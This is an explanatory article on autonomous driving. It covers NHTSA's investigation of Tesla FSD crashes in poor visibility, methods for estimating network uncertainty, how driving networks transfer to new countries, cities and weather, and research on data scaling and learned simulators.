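The agency's summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), says that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

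Tesla developed the degradation detector in 2021, when it moved to cameras alone. It reported the Arizona death to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after the crash, and started work on an improved detector the next day. When it later analysed the nine crashes, it judged that the update "may have affected" three of them. Even in those three, an earlier warning would have helped only if the driver had responded in time. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

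These nine crashes can't show how often warnings come late, because when a warning comes in time, there is usually no crash to report. NHTSA also believes such crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying all of them consistently.

The list of possible cases has also grown. In December 2025, NHTSA asked for data on 22 reported incidents, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). In March 2026 it asked for data on eight more, according to a letter of the same title. When the agency opened EA26002, it named six recent incidents as potentially related to poor visibility.

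Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over ‘Full-Self Driving’* (2026) notes that an engineering analysis can lead to a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says that the agency usually finishes one within 18 months, in this case by September 2027. Electrek also reports that condensation can form between a camera's lens and its cover, that FSD sometimes keeps driving without detecting it, and that software may be unable to repair this fault.

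### "Photon counting" and "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. One is about "direct photon counting", which Tesla described on an earnings call in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla to explain how it works, say which cars have it, and provide all test results in poor visibility.

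The name suggests that Tesla feeds the network raw readings from the camera sensor and skips the processing that makes an image look good to people. That could help, because processing throws away detail. Suppose a raw reading can take 4,096 values and a processed one only 256. A sky at 4,010 and a white trailer at 4,000 differ in the raw data, but if the software divides both by 16 and rounds down, both become 250 and the network can't tell the trailer from the sky by brightness.

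Raw readings can't distinguish the sky from the trailer if both are too bright for the sensor, because every pixel then records the maximum value, 4,095, and no later step can recover the difference. A shorter exposure can keep the bright areas within range, but it captures less light from the dark ones. Raw readings also can't restore light that fog or dust has scattered away. Photon counting may well reduce glare, but "eliminates" is a strong claim, and Tesla has not made its tests of it public.

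NHTSA also asked for emails, test records and technical reports related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had given the agency earlier in the investigation. NHTSA wrote that the document seemed particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

The document's contents are not public. Electrek thinks it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches things cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, which would also fit a proposal or a report on a single incident. If Electrek is right, the document would be important evidence that Tesla knew of the gap and of a possible remedy.

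Tesla's replies were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". By early December, no reply had become public and Tesla had announced no recall over visibility. If Tesla has replied, the public may never see most of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of an earlier response secret permanently. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Tesla also claimed confidentiality for all its answers about the safety of its Texas Robotaxis, including in poor weather.

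### When should the warning sound?

NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's reasons are not public, but anyone designing a warning system has to balance missed dangers against false alarms.

A detector gives each moment of video a score and warns the driver if the score passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the view is dangerously poor in one minute of driving out of 1,000. The detector catches 95% of the bad minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the good ones. In 100,000 minutes it would produce:

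- 95 correct warnings and 5 misses in the 100 bad minutes
- 999 false alarms in the 99,900 good minutes

Although the detector sounds accurate, more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false. Drivers would soon find a loud chime annoying. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses. NHTSA has therefore asked how many correct warnings, false alarms and misses two versions of the detector produced, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It has also asked what Tesla gave up to reduce false braking.

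A car can also respond to a poor view by slowing down, without waiting for a driver. If it can see *d* metres ahead, reacts in *t* seconds and brakes at *b* metres per second squared, its speed *v* should satisfy:

v × t + v² / (2b) ≤ d

With 50 metres of clear view, half a second to react and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed is about 22 metres per second, or 49 mph. At 67 mph the car would need 90 metres to stop. A driverless car has nobody to warn, so it needs a rule that limits its speed to what it can stop from within its clear view. But the rule works only if the software estimates accurately how far it can see, and in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD often failed to detect that its view had shrunk.

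In its request, the agency considered Tesla's advertising alongside these failures. It quoted 15 public statements, including Tesla's claim that FSD (Supervised) "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each one implies more capability than the system has. The whiteout claim may be true of the drive in the video Tesla was replying to, but it would still be poor guidance for a driver deciding whether to trust FSD in the next snowstorm.

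### How a network can estimate its own uncertainty

Besides checking the image, engineers can look for signs of uncertainty in a network's output or internal features to tell when it is unreliable.

Many networks attach a probability to what they detect. These probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the network is right. If a network gives each of 1,000 traffic lights a 90% probability of being green, about 900 of them should be green. If only 700 are, the network is overconfident. Engineers can measure this on recordings they held back from training and rescale the probabilities to fit. But the correction may not hold in conditions those recordings don't cover. If they come from clear days, the network may be overconfident again in fog.

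**Ensembles.** Engineers can train several networks of the same design from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. For M networks with steering commands aₘ and an average of ā:

disagreement = (1/M) Σ (aₘ − ā)²

On an ordinary bend, five networks might steer 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees, a variance of 0.4. In front of a strange obstacle, they might steer −10, 0, 5, 10 and 20 degrees, a variance of 100. The average is 5 degrees both times, so a single steering command would not show the difference. The networks may also disagree because it is equally safe to pass an obstacle on either side, so a large variance doesn't always mean that the situation is unfamiliar to them.

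Running five networks takes about five times the computing of running one, which is a lot for a car that has 28 milliseconds for each command. The two chips in Tesla's cars run identical networks and would misread a scene in the same way, so they don't form an ensemble.

**Unfamiliar-input detectors.** These compare the current scene with the training data. If h(x) is the list of internal features that the network computes for an image *x*, a simple version finds the nearest training example:

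unfamiliarity = smallest distance between h(x) and any h(xᵢ)

The software raises an alarm if this distance is too large. A first snowfall might trigger the alarm even if nobody had built a snow detector, but so might a harmless mural on a wall. The software can also miss something important. If the network never learned to register a certain detail, scenes with and without it will have the same features.

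None of these methods can rely on strange driving as a sign that the car cannot see. Li and colleagues' test of VAD with blank images showed that a network can plan a smooth, sensible path without any view of the road.

### Blurred images and clear mistakes

A blurred image is comparatively easy to detect because the evidence is in the image itself. Fog lowers the contrast between neighbouring pixels, and glare fills whole areas with the maximum pixel value. Engineers can also make training examples easily by adding artificial fog to clear recordings, which means they know the right answer for each one. Tesla's detector still missed real cases, perhaps because haze can build up gradually and because a clear view of a pale sky or a white wall also has little contrast.

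Errors are harder to detect when the image is clear but the network misidentifies an object. If it classifies a truck as a fence, an image-quality check will find nothing wrong. Detecting the error would require identifying the truck correctly, which the software has just failed to do.

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five networks misreads 1% of a certain kind of scene. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together in one of every 10 billion such scenes. If all five had learned the same shortcut from the same data, they would be wrong together in 1% of those scenes and would agree each time. Real ensembles fall between these extremes, and their shared errors are dangerous because the ensemble makes them with high confidence.

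The software can also check for errors by comparing frames over time. If a car it has been tracking ahead disappears from one frame to the next, with nowhere to go, the software can treat the disappearance as an error. This could reveal the failure in some of the crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle, but not in those in which it never detected one. Tesla can find both kinds of failure by comparing predictions with what happened next, but too late to help the car involved.

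On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that cones, flares and emergency lights marked the closure, and that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on or that poor visibility played a part. If it was on, the cameras may still have recorded the cones and flares clearly, and then even an ideal degradation detector would not have given a warning.

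A second type of sensor can expose some of these mistakes. If lidar detects a solid object where the cameras show open road, one of them is wrong, and the software can slow the car without determining which. Cameras with overlapping views provide a weaker check because the same glare or misleading shape can cause errors in all of them. But lidar and radar can check only where things are and how they are moving, so they can't reveal that a network is responding to a green light meant for another lane.

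## How well does driving skill carry over to new cities, countries and weather?

A car's cameras may have a perfectly clear view of a junction in a country where its network has never driven. Whether the car then does the right thing depends on how the place differs from the roads in its training. Four kinds of difference matter:

- *Appearance*: buildings, signs, light and weather look different.
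- *Road layout*: lanes are narrower, junctions have other shapes, or traffic keeps to the other side.
- *Traffic rules*: the same signal or marking calls for a different action.
- *Driving habits*: other people leave smaller gaps, give way less often, or ride scooters where the network has rarely met them.

### One junction in three countries

The rules for turning at a red light differ between countries. In most of the United States, a car may turn right at a plain red light after stopping completely if nothing is coming. In China it may also turn right at a plain red light if it gives way to others, but not at a red arrow, and it may have to cross a steady flow of scooters. In Britain the equivalent is a left turn, and the car must wait for green.

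A network may well cope with a change in appearance. A British traffic light has a differently shaped housing, but the lamp is still red, so a network trained on many kinds of light will probably compute much the same internal features for it. A change in rules is harder because better vision doesn't help. The network computes its action as a = f(x, θ), where x is the input and θ the parameters, so with fixed parameters the same input always gives the same action. If two countries require different actions for the same input, no setting of the parameters can be right in both.

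Mixed training data can hide this problem. For a scene *x*, a network that imitates drivers from several countries learns roughly:

chance of turning = Σ (chance that x is in country c) × (share of drivers in c who turned)

Suppose 99% of the clips come from the United States, where 80% of drivers turned on red, and 1% come from Britain, where nobody did. If the network can't distinguish the two countries, it will predict a 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79%, chance of turning on red in both. The mistake in Britain will barely raise its average error because so few of the clips are British.

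The network can learn to wait if it can identify Britain, from traffic on the left or from a country code among its inputs, but it still needs British examples or some other training in the rule. In his June 2026 talk, Elluswamy listed "custom prompts" among the inputs Tesla's network can take. Tesla could use these to supply the country, though he didn't say that it does.

### "Literally zero China data"

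Tesla released its driver assistance for Chinese city streets in February 2025. Elluswamy said the company had "literally zero China data" when it shipped its first software there, and called this "pure generalization". He showed customers' clips from narrow mountain roads. In one, the Tesla meets an oncoming car where neither can pass, and reverses a long way until there is room. In others, it backs up for sheep or drives through dense fog.

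The reversing clip is impressive because the car has to judge both the space and what the other driver will do. It suggests that some skill with unfamiliar layouts and behaviour carried over. But none of these clips depends on a traffic rule specific to China, and Elluswamy chose them because they went well.

The claim of "zero China data" also needs qualifying. Musk told investors in January 2025 that Tesla could not send video from its Chinese cars abroad, and that the American government would not let it train in China. Tesla was therefore training on internet videos of Chinese streets and using a simulator to teach the network about bus lanes. If that training went into the first release, the claim is true only of recordings from Tesla's own cars.

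Musk named bus lanes as one of the biggest challenges in China. Many are closed to cars only at certain hours, so a car can be allowed in a lane at 11 am but not at 8 am. The software has to get the hours from the sign or its map and compare them with the current time. Learning from American drivers would rarely have required a network to do this.

The first weeks in China suggested that the preparation had not been enough. Owners posted videos of Teslas driving in bus and bicycle lanes, using the wrong lane at junctions and running red lights. Electrek reported that drivers were being fined, in one case seven times on a single drive. The videos don't show how often these errors happen, and some of the errors may not be specific to China, since American drivers have sent NHTSA similar complaints. The bus-lane errors are better evidence that the system's driving skill did not carry over.

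Tesla did much better in a comparative test in July 2025. The Chinese car site Dongchedi put 36 models through hazards such as roadworks and a stopped truck at night, and Tesla's cars had the best motorway result, passing five of six scenarios. Musk pointed out that they had done so without local training data. The test was small, but the result is compatible with the fines, because the right response to a stopped truck is the same in China as in the United States, while the right response to a bus-lane sign differs.

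Tesla has since adapted the software to China. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Baidu, its map supplier there, had sent engineers to Tesla's Beijing office to help the software make better use of lane and signal data. By early 2026 Tesla said it had a training centre in the country. So if later versions drive well in China, that isn't evidence that driving skill transfers without local data. To test the original claim, Tesla would have to compare the same version's violations per kilometre in China and the United States, before adapting it to China.

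### Europe

European authorities began to approve FSD (Supervised) in 2026. By June, according to Elluswamy, Tesla had started shipping it in the Netherlands, Estonia and Lithuania. He showed a Dutch drive in which the car passes roadworks, then moves right to make room for a cyclist on a narrow bridge.

This release is a weaker test of transfer than the Chinese one, because Tesla had much more opportunity to prepare. In November 2025 it said it had driven more than a million kilometres in internal tests on roads in 17 European countries. Engineers could find and correct local errors during those tests, before customers used the system. Regulators approved the system for use with a supervising driver, which does not show that American driving habits suit European roads.

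Priority from the right would be a good test of whether driving skill carries over to a new country. At many junctions without signs in continental Europe, a driver must give way to anyone coming from the right, even from an apparently minor side street. The only clue that the rule applies is the lack of signs and markings. A network trained mostly on traffic from American main roads may predict that the car in the side street will wait. The mistake would not show up on most drives because the side street is usually empty.

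Tesla does not appear to have published figures on interventions or violations by country. Such figures would show whether each new European country is easier for the system than the last, as one would expect where signs and priority rules are similar.

### From Boston to Singapore

Researchers can control what a network is trained on, which makes their experiments easier to interpret than a product release. Many use the nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore. The usual nuScenes test includes both cities in its training and test data, as *CityGen* (2026) points out, so a good score doesn't show that a planner can handle a new city.

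Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a planner called SparseDrive only on the Boston recordings, then tested it on real camera images from three districts of Singapore (*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*). Its planned paths were on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres away in Singapore. The share of planned paths that ended in a collision rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore.

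The Singapore scenes might be harder, so a fair test also needs a planner with local training, tested on the same scenes. *RoCA* (2025) includes this comparison for scenes in which the car has to turn. Further training on human driving from the new city reduced SparseDrive's error by 26% when it moved from Boston to Singapore, and by 34% when it moved from Singapore to Boston. At least that much of the error came from unfamiliarity with the new city. However, both studies are open-loop.

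Fang and colleagues also adapted the network during the test by adjusting a tiny fraction of its parameters. One of the two signals they used was the gap between the car's predicted and actual positions. This recovered between 10% and 36% of the extra path error in Singapore. But a human was driving in these recordings, so the car's movements carried information about good driving. In a car that drives itself, the movements would follow the network's own plan, and the comparison could confirm a mistake.

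### How much does the side of the road matter?

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a closed-loop test that excluded visual appearance. Their network received the positions of nearby vehicles, lanes and road edges instead of camera images, and had nine seconds to reach a goal. They trained one version on 3,200 human-driven scenes from Boston and another on 3,200 from Singapore, then tested each in both cities.

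Traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. To measure how much this matters, the researchers also mirrored the maps so that traffic was on the side the network was trained on.

| Trained in | Tested in | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 55.8% |
| Boston | Singapore | 42.3% |
| Boston | Singapore, mirrored | 44.0% |
| Singapore | Singapore | 55.5% |
| Singapore | Boston | 36.7% |
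| Singapore | Boston, mirrored | 38.2% |

In Singapore, the Boston network did 13 percentage points worse than the local one, and mirroring recovered less than 2 of them. Driving on the wrong side did cause some crashes. In one Boston scene, a car controlled by the Singapore network stayed on the left and hit another head-on. But the Boston network's most common failure in Singapore was leaving the road, which happened in 36% of all runs, while 4% involved a collision. The researchers' examples include lanes narrower than those in Boston.

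The Boston network then practised by self-play in a simulator built from Singapore's map, with no recordings of local drivers. Its success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on the stage of training chosen. More practice on Boston's map helped much less. A network that also had recordings of human driving in Singapore did only slightly better, so the Boston network seems to have mainly lacked practice on the local layout.

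Those numbers are weaker evidence for the method than they appear. Recorded human drives reached the goal only 88% of the time after the researchers converted them to the simulator's coarse steering steps, so the top score doesn't mean the network drives better than a person. In the main test, the network also controlled every moving vehicle. The car therefore never had to deal with a Singaporean driver who behaved differently from itself, so the test is little evidence of how well it would handle local driving habits.

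*TerraZero* (2026) describes a driving network that learned by self-play, without human examples, and drove about as realistically after switching to the other side of the road. A version trained only on American maps scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, compared with 0.748 for a version whose training included Singapore. The researchers attribute this to varying how the vehicles moved during training and rewarding progress along the road.

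The difference may arise because a network that copies Boston drivers can learn either "keep to the right" or "follow the direction of your lane", which always lead to the same driving there. Only the second rule works in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. A reward for progress along the lane favours the second rule, and the map or the traffic shows the lane's direction. No similar method would teach a network that Britain forbids turning on red.

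### An unfamiliar simulated town

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, found a much larger drop. They trained three networks by reinforcement learning in one town of the CARLA simulator, then tested them on ten routes in each of five towns. Their own method, DriveVLM-RL, uses a vision-language model during training to judge how dangerous a situation is. The other two methods calculate rewards differently.

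| Method | Success in the training town | Success in four new towns | Average collision speed in the new towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 14.3% | 10.8 km/h |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 6.8% | 11.0 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 5.8% | 4.9 km/h |

DriveVLM-RL performed best in the training town but reached its destination least often in the new towns. The ranking in the new towns is uncertain because there were few successes. Three training runs for each method gave 120 trials, and the percentages correspond to about 17, 8 and 7 successes. DriveVLM-RL still collided at the lowest speeds in all four new towns, so its caution carried over better than its ability to complete a route.

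Poor vision can't explain these failures, because each network received the planned route and a top-down picture of the road drawn from the simulator's exact knowledge of the scene. In one new town, DriveVLM-RL reached its destination in 3% of trials but averaged only 0.17 collisions per trial, so most of its failures there must have ended in other ways, such as straying more than three metres from the centre of the lane, which stopped the trial. Some of the new towns also had big highways or roads on several levels, which a network trained in a single small town could not have practised on.

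### Snow, rain and night

Weather changes how a road looks but not its layout or rules. In *See Less, Drive Better*, Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to follow lanes and avoid obstacles on rural roads on dry summer days. They tested the networks in a simulator built from about two hours of real driving. The score is the share of a roughly 20-second drive that the car completed before leaving its lane, coming dangerously close to an object or pointing more than 30 degrees away from the lane.

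The oldest design in the comparison learned to interpret images from the driving data alone. Drive Anywhere and the researchers' own method, Stochastic Patch Selection, start from a large network already trained on images and text. This network describes each small patch of the image, and a smaller network turns the descriptions into steering and speed. Stochastic Patch Selection also hides half the patches at random in every frame, so the smaller network can't learn to rely on any one patch.

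| Test conditions | Driving data alone | Drive Anywhere | Stochastic Patch Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, dry summer day (as in training) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rural, snow | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Rural, summer night | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Urban, dry summer day | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Urban, rain | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

All three were perfect in familiar conditions, so testing them there could not have shown that one would fail almost immediately in snow. Most of the improvement in snow came from the pretrained network, which had presumably learned from pictures of winter roads. Tesla may get a similar benefit from the internet videos it used to train version 15's encoder.

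Stochastic Patch Selection did worse in a town in dry daylight than on a country road in snow. This fits the idea that driving skill carries over more easily to a new appearance than to a new layout, though towns also look different from country roads. The scores also depend on the particular recordings, since all three methods did better in town in the rain than in the dry. The test covers only 20 seconds of lane following, so it doesn't measure whether the car allows for a longer stopping distance on ice. The researchers also tested the network in a real car, but only on a park road and in an underground garage.

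The apparent effect of snow also depends on the measure used. Fang and colleagues added artificial snow to nuScenes images and tested six planners. For CoIRL-AD, the planner by Zheng and colleagues, the average path error rose only from 0.63 to about 0.64 metres, but the collision rate rose from 0.18% to 0.53%. This may be because the planner relies heavily on the car's own motion, as VAD did when Li and colleagues blanked out its cameras. Snow would then have little effect on the general course of the path and would cause errors only where the path had to avoid something.

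### What this implies for commercial cars

These experiments can isolate a cause where road tests cannot, because nobody can mirror the real Singapore or give a real car perfect knowledge of an unfamiliar town. The results show that a network can lose much of its skill when only the layout changes, even if it scores excellently where it was trained.

These studies can't be used to estimate a failure rate for FSD or Waymo. The 3,200 scenes that Wang and colleagues used total eight hours of driving, a tiny fraction of what Tesla's customers drive in a day. Training data from thousands of towns already include narrow lanes and odd junctions, so a new city may differ much less from what the network was trained on. But even a large dataset won't teach a network a foreign traffic rule if the data come from countries that don't have it. The effect of local habits is the least tested of the four,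 because simulated traffic rarely behaves like the drivers of a particular city.

### How Waymo and Wayve enter a new place

Waymo begins in a new city by mapping features such as lane markings, kerbs, signs and crossings in detail. Its cars then drive themselves with a specialist behind the wheel, then carry employees with nobody at the wheel, and finally carry the public. In Miami, this process took about a year. Preparations began in early 2025, the specialists left the driver's seat in November, and public rides started in January 2026.

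Waymo has taken longer to expand abroad. In April 2025 it announced that it would collect data in Tokyo with people driving its cars. Eighteen months later, all the cities it served were still in the United States. Wang and colleagues cite Tokyo as an example of the usual method, in which a company records human drivers in the new city and retrains its network on the recordings. They call this slow and expensive, and propose having the network practise on a map of the city as a cheaper substitute. A grant from Waymo funds Wang's research.

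According to Waymo, much of its cars' driving skill carries over to new cities. The company says it compares their driving in each new city with an established baseline, refines the software for local peculiarities, and finds fewer of these each time. This is plausible for American cities, which share most of their rules and road designs, but Waymo has not published the comparisons.

Wayve, whose software doesn't rely on detailed maps, says that a network trained mainly in Britain learned to drive as well in the United States as it did in Britain within eight weeks, using 500 hours of American driving. In 2025 Wayve tested its software in 500 cities. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the results, the network could drive without local data in cities similar enough to those in its training, but needed local recordings where traffic was distinctly different.

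The time a company takes to launch in a new city is a poor measure of how much driving skill fails to carry over. Waymo has to get permits, build depots, train emergency services and hire staff, however well its software drives. Even if the software drove perfectly from the first day, Waymo would need months of testing to confirm it. A short launch can be equally misleading, because a company may accept more risk or rely on a human driver to correct errors.

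A better measure would compare the rate of serious errors on arrival, before any local training, with the rate at home:

transfer loss = errors per 1,000 km on arrival / errors per 1,000 km at home

A ratio of 1 would mean that the system drives as well in the new place as in the old one. The amount of local driving needed to bring the ratio back to 1 would show how hard the gap is to close. Wayve's figure of 500 hours measures this, but Wayve chose the standard itself, and safety drivers were there to correct mistakes. The ratio should also be calculated separately for each type of error, because a car that brakes as well in London as in Phoenix might still turn left on red, which is illegal in London.

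## Do more data, simulated roads and reasoning models fix the rare cases?

Training data from one country may contain no examples of driving under another country's traffic rules. It may also contain no examples of a mattress falling off a lorry, because that hardly ever happens anywhere. Developers hope to deal with rare cases by collecting more driving data, generating it in simulators, and starting from models that have already learned about mattresses and lorries from pictures and text. All three approaches have improved driving networks in tests, but it is much less clear how far they help with the rarest events.

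### How quickly more data helps

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many trained networks, that relates their error to the amount of data and computing used to train them. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, looked for one at Waymo. They trained 84 networks on data from 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The networks received a list of lanes, traffic-light states and the positions of road users over the past five seconds, but no video. They predicted how eight road users, including the Waymo car, would move over the next 11 seconds.

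The researchers started from a formula that also describes language models:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training examples. The other letters are constants that depend on the task. If β were 0.3 (an invented value), ten times as much data would halve the last term, and a hundred times as much would quarter it. More data cannot reduce E, because other drivers are partly unpredictable.

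Error fell smoothly as the researchers used more computing, C, but the curve began to flatten. A formula with a constant fitted the results significantly better than one without:

error = a × C^b + constant

Here *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The flattening may mean the networks were close to the limit of what anyone can predict. It may also come from the set-up, since the networks saw some of the data more than once and the lists leave out details that a camera would record. According to the researchers' fit, the best way to use ten times the computing is with about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many examples.

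The larger networks also drove better. In 30-second closed-loop simulations, the researchers counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures fell as training grew, again levelling off towards a constant. This is more encouraging than the Grand Theft Auto experiment, in which the network with the lower error on recordings crashed more often. Baniodeh and colleagues note that they compared larger and smaller versions of one design, while earlier studies compared different designs.

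*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study at Nvidia, which used camera images and increased the data from 16 hours to 8,192 in nine doublings. A later paper, *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), describes the gains as roughly log-linear in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, meaning that each doubling improved performance by roughly the same amount. The first doubling required only 16 more hours of driving, whereas the ninth required 4,096.

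*DriveVLA-W0* aims to get more training signal from each hour of driving by having the network predict the coming images as well as the driver's path. A network that only imitates the path has a handful of numbers to learn from in each clip. Predicting images lets it learn from every pixel too. According to the paper's subtitle, this amplifies the benefit of more data.

### How long a fleet must wait

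Suppose a developer wants 1,000 examples of a situation that a car meets once in ten million miles. The fleet must drive:

1,000 × 10 million = 10 billion miles

Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's customers drive about 4.4 million hours a day. At an assumed average of 30 mph, that is 132 million miles a day, so they would meet a situation that occurs on average once every 10 million miles 1,000 times in about 76 days. Waymo's robotaxis, which drive 50 million miles a quarter, would need 50 years to meet it as often. The 5.6 million miles in Waymo's scaling study would more likely than not contain no example of it.

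This is the best argument for Tesla's approach, but the 76-day estimate holds only if the cars recognise and save every example. If their triggers catch one in 20, the wait is more than four years. For a situation met once in a billion miles, collecting 1,000 examples would take 21 years even with perfect triggers. The examples may also be too similar. A thousand clips of ladders on dry motorways would not include a ladder on a wet bend at night.

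### Average error and rare errors

Scaling laws usually describe average error, which rare cases barely affect. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how rare difficult scenes are in 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs. An automatic search using hand-written rules and Google's Gemini model picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the driving.

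With invented errors of 1 in ordinary scenes and 10 in rare ones, the average is:

0.9997 × 1 + 0.0003 × 10 = 1.0027

Eliminating the rare error would lower the average by only 0.3%, while cutting the ordinary error by a tenth would lower it by 10%. So the average can fall steadily without any progress on rare cases.

Waymo's closed-loop results are some evidence that the two fall together, because the researchers chose the test scenes to be interesting and diverse. But an interesting scene may still be fairly common, and the study counted driving too slowly as a failure. It has no separate curve for collisions or for the rarest scenes.

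In the Nvidia study, 91.8% of the data is lane keeping, 5.2% is turns and 3% is lane changes. The researchers plotted a separate scaling curve for each, which is better than reporting one average. With large amounts of data, the bigger network improved faster on all three. But even 3% of 8,192 hours is nearly 250 hours of lane changes, far more than anyone has of rare events such as a mattress falling onto the road.

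Developers can include clips of rare events in the training data more often than those events occur on the road, as Tesla does when it selects clips from its fleet. Errors on these clips then have more effect on training, but the network may also learn to treat the events as common. If pedestrians step into the road in a tenth of the training clips, the car may start braking for people who are only standing on the pavement.

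### How a simulator learns from the same recordings

A simulator can produce a rare event without waiting for one. Each recorded moment contains the past video *x*, the driver's action *a* and the video that followed, *x′*. The driving network, or *policy*, learns to produce the action from the video. For a world model, engineers move the action from the output to the input:

policy: a = f(x)

world model: x′ = g(x, a)

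In his October 2025 talk, Elluswamy called this inverting the "state-action pairs", and noted that the data costs Tesla almost nothing extra. The policy should learn only from good drivers, but the world model can learn from any driving, since it also has to learn what happens after bad actions.

Tesla then connects the two networks in a loop:

1. Engineers choose a real clip as the starting point.
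2. The policy computes the next steering and acceleration.
3. The world model generates what all eight cameras would record after that action.
4. The generated video goes back into the policy, and the loop repeats.

Elluswamy showed generated drives of more than a minute, with eight 5-megapixel views that stayed consistent with one another. Another generated drive lasted six minutes, with a person driving. Tesla also started a simulation from a year-old recording in which the car had come too close to a pedestrian, and a newer policy moved aside as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a parked car. Engineers can alter a recording, for example by making a car in the next lane cut across while the other traffic behaves as before. They can also train the policy by reinforcement learning in the simulation.

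In Waymo's scaling study, Baniodeh and colleagues used a simpler kind of simulation, in which some road users repeated their recorded movements and others were learned models that could react to the Waymo car. They also describe their own network, which predicts the movements of eight road users together, as a simple form of world model. Because the network handles positions instead of images, it can't show when glare would hide a road user from a camera.

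### When the simulator is wrong

A learned simulator can be wrong in situations missing from its data, which are the ones engineers most want to simulate. Suppose nearly all the recordings of mattresses on motorways show drivers braking or steering round them. If a simulated car then hits one at 70 mph, the simulator might show the mattress sliding harmlessly underneath. A policy that drives straight at mattresses would pass a test in this simulator, and reinforcement learning there would reward it for not slowing down.

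The simulated video could look perfect even if the cars in it moved wrongly. Elluswamy pointed out that details such as wheel rims match from one camera to the next, but this doesn't show that a skidding car would end up in the right place. Tesla's fleet does record real crashes, but the company still has to show that its simulator has learned from them to simulate crashes accurately.

Engineers could check this in two ways. They could take recorded near-crashes that were not in the world model's training data, give the model the first few seconds and the driver's real actions, and measure how far the generated outcome is from the real one. They could also test whether versions of the policy that fail more often in simulation also fail more often on the road. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest of the problems he discussed, but gave no figures from either check.

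*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies less on recordings of rare events. The researchers write an instruction for each unusual road user, such as a person moving traffic cones or a police officer directing cars, and a language model chooses that person's actions. They built more than 230 scenes this way.

One group of these scenes tests whether planners avoid collisions. The planners had trained only on ordinary driving, and the best of them, PDM Hybrid, scored 0.651 out of 1. Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, made the most progress along its routes (0.935) but scored only 0.425 for safety. PDM Closed, which follows hand-written rules, scored 0.767 for safety. Camera errors can't explain these failures, because the planners received the positions of everyone nearby.

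The simulated people were not entirely realistic. Their acceleration was close to that in real recordings, but they moved about twice as fast, at 2.04 metres a second rather than 0.97. In a subset of scenes that the researchers could check automatically, the road users followed their instructions 88.9% of the time. So some of the planners' failures may come from behaviour that is rare in real pedestrians.

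### Generating the missing cameras

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses generated video to make training data. Dashcams record many rare events, but only from the front, and driving networks usually need several views. The software estimates how the car moved and generates five views to the sides and rear.

They tested the data on Alpamayo R1, an Nvidia driving model that writes out its reasoning. They trained it further on different sets of clips, then ran it in closed-loop simulations of rare events such as roadworks and unusual vehicles.

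| Further training | Score (higher is better) | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random clips and rare clips with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random clips and rare clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same, plus Waymo's rare clips with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

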